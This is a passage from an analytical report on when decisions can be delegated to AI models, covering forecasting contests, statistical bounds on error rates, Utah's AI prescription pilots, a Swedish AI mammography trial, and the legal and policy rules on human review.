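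This can happen even when the cases are not new in kind. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, but is equally confident on both. If a tenth of the cases are unusual, the error rate is 8.5%. If their share rises to 40%, the error rate becomes 19%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. A developer can detect such a shift by continuing to check a sample of accepted answers, but only after some of the extra errors have happened.

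### Forecasting contests

Forecasting provides the strongest evidence that systems built on language models can produce good probabilities. The events have not happened yet, so nobody can train on the answers, and contests score the probabilities once the outcomes are known.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with automated ones, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be ahead by as much as 6. Even a 6-point lead for the professionals would be much smaller than their 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025.

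The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, typical questions in the spring round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest where they can compete but not win prizes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that they finished first and second. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to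 strict head-to-head tests.

Rank in the Cup also depends on how many questions a forecaster answers, and answering all of them is much easier for a program than for a person with a job. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd in a field of more than 1,100 in spring 2026. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone ranked above it had answered that many too.

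A third comparison, ForecastBench, includes "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a result consistent with the Metaculus tie. But for some questions, the benchmark shows forecasters the current prediction market price, which is already a good probability. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that leading systems may be repackaging market prices, and that many of the questions can be settled from sports or climate databases. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters because a system that copies market prices has no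 source for its probabilities when there is no market.

### How forecasting systems reach their probabilities

The leading entries run strong general models inside a program that searches for information, asks for several forecasts and processes the results, rather than giving an assistant a single prompt. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, winning bots combine several forecasts, correct their calibration afterwards, limit extreme probabilities and use more research sources. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* reports that these choices matter much more now that most entrants use frontier models.

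Machines have their clearest advantage in research. De Neufville describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, it can do analysis that would take de Neufville a week. It can therefore look up how often similar events have happened, where a person would rely on judgement.

Combining forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel. Suppose one run of a model gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 50%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the average is 0.53 and the combined forecast scores 0.49. The gain is 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts. Averaging forecasts that agree therefore gains nothing, even if they are all wrong. Adding weak forecasters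 can also make the result worse. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

Limiting extreme forecasts reduces the log score's heavy penalty for confident errors. If a bot lowers a forecast of 99.9% to 97%, its score is 0.03 worse when the event happens and 3.4 better when it doesn't. The limit therefore improves a contest score on average if such forecasts fail more than about 0.9% of the time. But it makes the forecasts less useful for decisions where errors do serious harm, because a bot limited to 97% can't reach a threshold of 99%.

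A contest score combines calibration and discrimination, so a bot that ties with professionals may still be poorly calibrated. Checking whether events it rates at 90% happen 90% of the time requires a calibration curve, and even a good overall curve can hide problems in one area. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters are also sometimes overconfident in their reasoning. A buyer of forecasts would want a separate curve for the kind of question at hand.

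### What carries over to other decisions

The methods transfer best to decisions that recur often and have clear, early outcomes. A hospital predicting which patients will return within 30 days can record a probability for each patient, compare it with what happened a month later, and refit the correction. This resembles a forecasting contest, with the advantage that all the questions are the same kind.

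When outcomes take decades, as with pension advice, the model will have been replaced long before anyone can score its predictions. A developer can score forecasts of intermediate results, such as returns over the next year, but good calibration over one year does not show that the model is calibrated over thirty. Training on simulated outcomes avoids the wait, but the model also learns the simulator's mistakes.

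Someone choosing a policy also needs to know what would happen under each option, but most contests use a different type of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but are still behind the best human forecasters.

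Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, a bad economy might help the opposition win an election and then persist, so the forecast "if the opposition wins, the economy will be bad" could be correct even though its victory did no harm. In the real world, nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice, so the institute is testing systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe both outcomes.

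Probabilities are hard to estimate or check when there are few precedents, as with progress in AI. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. These forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in one direction are a sign of poor calibration, though a single miss would prove little because events with a 5% chance do happen. Their good record on elections and company results did not reveal this problem.

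When people disagree about aims, better probabilities settle only part of the question. A system might forecast how a school reform would affect test scores, costs and teacher turnover. Later events could show whether each forecast was good, but not how much weight each effect should have. Someone must also define success before a system can estimate the probability that the reform will "succeed", and that probability may be 80% under one definition and 30% under another. De Neufville makes the related point that decision-makers rarely learn from a single forecast why something is likely or what would change it. AI systems can easily answer many such follow-up questions, but contests score only the final probability, so a good contest record is no evidence that the explanations are sound.

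## Conditions for delegating consequential choices

Delegation means letting a model's choice take effect without a person deciding the case first. An organisation has to consider each type of decision separately, because a model that handles refund requests well may still assess loan applications poorly.

### What to ask about a type of decision

Delegation depends first on whether anyone will learn how the decisions turned out, and how soon. Without outcomes, nobody can measure the error rate or notice that it has risen. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund complains within days, while the harm from bad pension advice may take decades to appear. Outcomes may also be visible for only one of the possible decisions. A lender finds out whether the applicants it approved repay, but never whether those it rejected would have.

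The decision threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, and that depends on whether someone can undo it. Deleting a database that has no backup therefore calls for a higher threshold than delaying a refund, which the company can still pay. Someone must also notice an error in time to undo it, so reversibility helps little when outcomes take a long time to appear.

Test results apply only to cases like those in the test, and even among those, the model has to escalate the ones it can't handle. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a model overestimates its accuracy by some amount, its effective threshold for acting falls by the same amount. Suppose an error costs as much as 20 reviews, so the model should act only when it has at least a 95% chance of being right. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will act on cases where its chance is 85%. Acting on such a case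 costs the equivalent of 3 reviews on average, while escalating it costs 1.

A developer has to test both how overconfident a model is and how readily it escalates, because measuring the first doesn't show the second. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, far above what any of the tested models achieved, yet it escalated most cases.

Fixed triggers can cover some dangers without relying on the model's confidence in its answer, although the system still has to recognise when a trigger applies. In Legion Health's pilot of AI prescription renewals, requests go straight to a clinician if there are signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

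A poor result on one of these points may be tolerable if another makes up for it. Slow outcomes matter less when errors do little harm, and serious errors matter less when people can catch and reverse them quickly. If errors are serious and nobody ever learns the outcome, there is no evidence to justify delegating the choice.

### How many clean cases are enough

If a model handles n independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate given earlier, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%.

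The more an error costs relative to a review, the more evidence is needed before an assistant can act without review. If an error costs R times as much as a review, skipping the review is worthwhile when the failure rate is at most 1/R. After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so n must be at least 3R for that bound to be low enough.

| Cost of an error, in reviews | Highest acceptable failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
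|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 60 | about 95 |
| 100 | 1% | 300 | about 470 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 | about 470,000 |

To pass reliably, a model needs a failure rate far below the limit. A model that fails at half the limit has a 22% chance of getting through 3R cases without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance.

These numbers are strict because an organisation that follows them must be nearly certain before it delegates the first case. One that keeps checking outcomes and can stop at any time could reasonably start sooner, because it can react before many errors accumulate. But the calculation also assumes that cases are independent, which makes the numbers more lenient, and the results apply only to the version of the model that was tested.

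When errors are rare and severe, counting them in ordinary cases soon becomes impractical. If an error costs as much as 100,000 reviews, someone would have to review 300,000 cases to justify delegating the decision. Testing the dangerous cases directly takes far fewer. Suppose severe errors occur only among the 1% of patients whose rash is not what it seems. A sample of 500 ordinary patients would include about five of them. If a developer instead collects 500 such patients and the model handles them all correctly, the upper bound on the rate of severe errors is 0.6% within the group and 0.006% overall. Reaching the same overall bound with ordinary patients would take 50,000 of them. To test this way, the developer must know in advance which cases are dangerous.

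A developer can also limit the harm the model can do, for example by capping refunds at $100 or restricting prescriptions to a short list of drugs. Engineers can verify the limit by inspecting and testing the program that enforces it. The limit lowers R, whereas more test cases only improve the estimate of p.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The company, Nolla Health, has patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The AI prescribes only treatments that patients apply to the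 skin.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. The last column below adds the 3/n bound.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Upper bound if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
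| 3 | No number given | A 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Depends on the number reviewed |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first condition allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases, after which the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. The condition on adverse events is also easier to meet than it sounds. A treatment that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of causing no such harm among 500 patients.

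That is less worrying for acne than for heart disease. Most wrong choices of cream do little harm, and the patient can stop using it. If avoiding such an error is worth 20 reviews, 60 clean cases are enough. The serious risk is a rare error, such as treating a dangerous condition as acne, and the first 500 patients will provide little evidence about it. Protection has to come from other safeguards, such as the narrow choice of drugs and patients' access to a physician through the app.

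Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Ten thousand independent cases without a failure would lower the bound on the failure rate to 0.03%. But Fadul gave no error rate, and this bound would apply to Utah's patients only if the test cases resembled them.

Physicians' agreement has the same weakness as a rater's approval, because physicians give it before anyone knows whether the treatment worked. Acne creams often take two or three months to work fully, but the first stage can end after four weeks. Weekly check-ins with patients fill part of this gap, and the company sends the state monthly reports that include any outcomes it observes. But without a comparison group, those reports can't show whether patients did better or worse than they would have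 with a dermatologist.

In the third stage, sampling will find common errors but may miss rare ones for a long time. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong. Each has a 90% chance of being left out of a 10% sample, so physicians have a 35% chance of seeing none of the 10 in a given month. The chance of seeing none over three months is only 4%. If just one prescription a month is wrong, it takes about seven months to have an even chance of seeing one. Physicians should find errors that cause side effects sooner, because they review all of those cases.

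### The dispute over prescription renewals

Utah had already let an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions in a pilot program. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes painkillers, injectable drugs and ADHD medicines. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers 192 drugs, and physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

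If all 1,250 went well, the bound on the failure rate would be 0.24%. But the sample would average only six or seven patients per drug, so a fault that affected one uncommon drug could easily go unnoticed.

Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports that the board called for an end to the pilot. The state pointed out in its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that the AI must pass cases with conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal about three months after the launch, according to the department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

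The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that in pilots of this kind human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Occasional review is enough to measure the error rate if the sample is large and random, but it doesn't protect patients outside the sample. A physician can stop an error by reviewing a prescription before approving it, but a week later can only limit the damage. The objection is therefore strong where harm is quick or permanent and much weaker for a cream the patient can stop using.

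### A trial that waited for outcomes

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening offers far better evidence. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI was a specialised system for reading mammograms, not an assistant trained with RLHF. It assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

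The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years after the last one. These include cancers that screening missed, so the researchers had to wait for outcomes instead of asking radiologists whether they agreed with the AI.

| Measure | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
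| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result only just met their standard. The trial had about 106,000 participants but only about 175 interval cancers, and the estimate's precision depends on the number of cancers. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take roughly four times as many women.

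The higher share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant. The increase held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, so the AI is less likely to have mainly added harmless findings. The trial did not measure deaths. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, earlier results from the same trial showed that radiologists had 44% less reading work.

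Sweden's screening programme let the AI decide only how much human attention each scan received. At least one radiologist still read every scan. The result supports delegating that decision, but it is not evidence that the AI, let alone a general assistant, could read scans alone.

### When the human alternative also makes mistakes

A fair test of delegation compares the model with the people who would otherwise decide, and those people also make mistakes. In the trial, two radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers. People are often overconfident too, as most participants in Li and colleagues' experiment were.

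The rule used above assumes that a reviewer is always right. If reviewers make the same kind of error at a rate h, escalating a case costs 1 + Rh on average, and acting without review pays whenever the model's failure rate is at most

h + 1/R.

With R = 1,000 and a perfect reviewer, the limit is 0.1%, which takes 3,000 cases without an error to establish. If reviewers fail in 0.5% of cases, the limit rises to 0.6%, and 500 cases without an error are enough. This is the best argument for delegating more, but it requires a reliable figure for h, the reviewers' failure rate. Organisations seldom have one, because they check their staff's decisions less closely than a new model's. A randomised trial measures the failure rates of both the reviewers and the model on the same kinds of cases.

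Waiting for a person can also cause harm, which raises the limit further. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic cites average waits of about 26 days for a new patient's appointment in major US cities, and that patients who can't get refills go without their medicine. The company has an interest in the argument. People renewing a prescription are usually not new patients, so the figure is more relevant to the acne pilot, but a month's delay does little harm to most people with mild acne. The argument is strongest for treatments where delay is dangerous and the decision is routine.

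Rapid progress also favours delegation, since a test of last year's model may understate what the current one can do. But a developer who replaces the model every few months and tests each version on 500 new cases never gets the upper bound on the error rate below 0.6%. Running each new version on recorded cases with known outcomes before it decides any real ones would help, but it cannot show how patients would have responded to a treatment they never received.

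### Longer tasks and higher reliability

Many decisions are part of a longer piece of work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's time horizon. In March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a time horizon of about an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

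Both figures fit a simple curve on which the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task:

odds of success = (horizon at 50%) / (length of task).

The table applies this curve to a horizon of one hour and to a hypothetical later model with a horizon of 20 hours.

| Success rate required | Longest task, one-hour model | Longest task, 20-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 20 hours |
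| 80% | 15 minutes | 5 hours |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 12 minutes |

The rows for 90% and 99% are extrapolated from METR's two figures, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons varies by model. Horizons are now much longer than in 2025, but on this curve a model's horizon would still have to double between six and seven times before the model could complete at 99% reliability the tasks it now completes at 50%.

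The easier a result is to check, the less reliable the model needs to be. A programmer with good tests can use a model that succeeds half the time, by discarding the failures and trying again. Most of METR's tasks are of this kind, since they involve software and have clear criteria for success. A company that lets a model negotiate a contract may not discover a bad clause for years, so it should delegate much shorter pieces of the work and check each before the next begins, to keep errors from compounding.

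### What the rules on human involvement protect

Developers and lawmakers also restrict delegation, sometimes for reasons other than model error. A rule has such a reason if it would still serve a purpose even if the model were never wrong.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". They list 13 areas, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and law enforcement. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* applies a similar rule to the company's agent, which can carry out tasks on websites. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, adds that a licensed professional must be involved in tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice.

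Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements, including human oversight and telling people that AI is involved, for uses that carry an elevated risk of harm to individuals. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* specifies that these requirements apply when consumers receive the model's output, not to dealings between businesses. An earlier version of the policy required a qualified professional to review content before consumers saw it and made the business responsible for the content's accuracy.

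Both companies' rules are based mainly on accountability. They set no level of accuracy above which human review is unnecessary, and they would ensure that somebody answers for the decision even if the model never erred. They don't require evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes, so a person who approves everything might formally satisfy them.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies no matter how accurate the system is. The article exempts decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

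Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply when a person makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding about a loan.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them, stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The duty aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so better accuracy would remove only some of the need for it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December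 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

A low error rate can justify delegating a decision to a model when the rule only requires accuracy, but it can't satisfy a rule that protects people's rights. For example, a bank might show that its model judges loan applications better than its staff do and still owe a rejected applicant a hearing with a person.

### Responsibility and skill

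A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems it causes. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says it is unclear whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility. Courts haven't settled the question, mostly because nobody has brought them a case that raises it.

Utah has dealt with part of the problem by contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also specifies that the state does not endorse the technology. An injured patient would still have to bring and prove a claim, but the company couldn't use its terms of service as a defence.

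Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that prescribing has until now required years of education, supervised training and a formal licence. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the same university, and other experts quoted by Sunil accept that AI might prescribe but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The standards need not be identical, because a medical degree is indirect evidence that someone will prescribe well, and measured results for thousands of patients would be more direct. But the pilots' early stages are much too small to measure rare harms, while a licensing exam at least tests doctors on dangerous conditions they may seldom see.

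A doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. If an AI misreads one kind of rash, it may do so for every patient who has it.

Doctors' skill is harder to measure, and a one-year pilot is too short to show a decline. Fadul argues that dermatologists who see fewer acne cases can spend more time on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. That would be a benefit, but doctors also learn from routine cases what ordinary skin looks like. If most people with acne never see a doctor, fewer doctors will be able to review the next version of the AI or take over when it fails. The Swedish trial avoided this problem by keeping a radiologist on every scan, but this gave up more than half of the possible saving in work.

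A cheaper safeguard would be to randomly assign a small share of cases to people who don't see the AI's answer. At 5%, doctors alone would decide 500 cases in a service with 10,000 patients. This would keep some doctors in practice and supply the human error rate needed for the comparison with the model, but those 500 patients would wait longer for a decision, and some might get a worse one.
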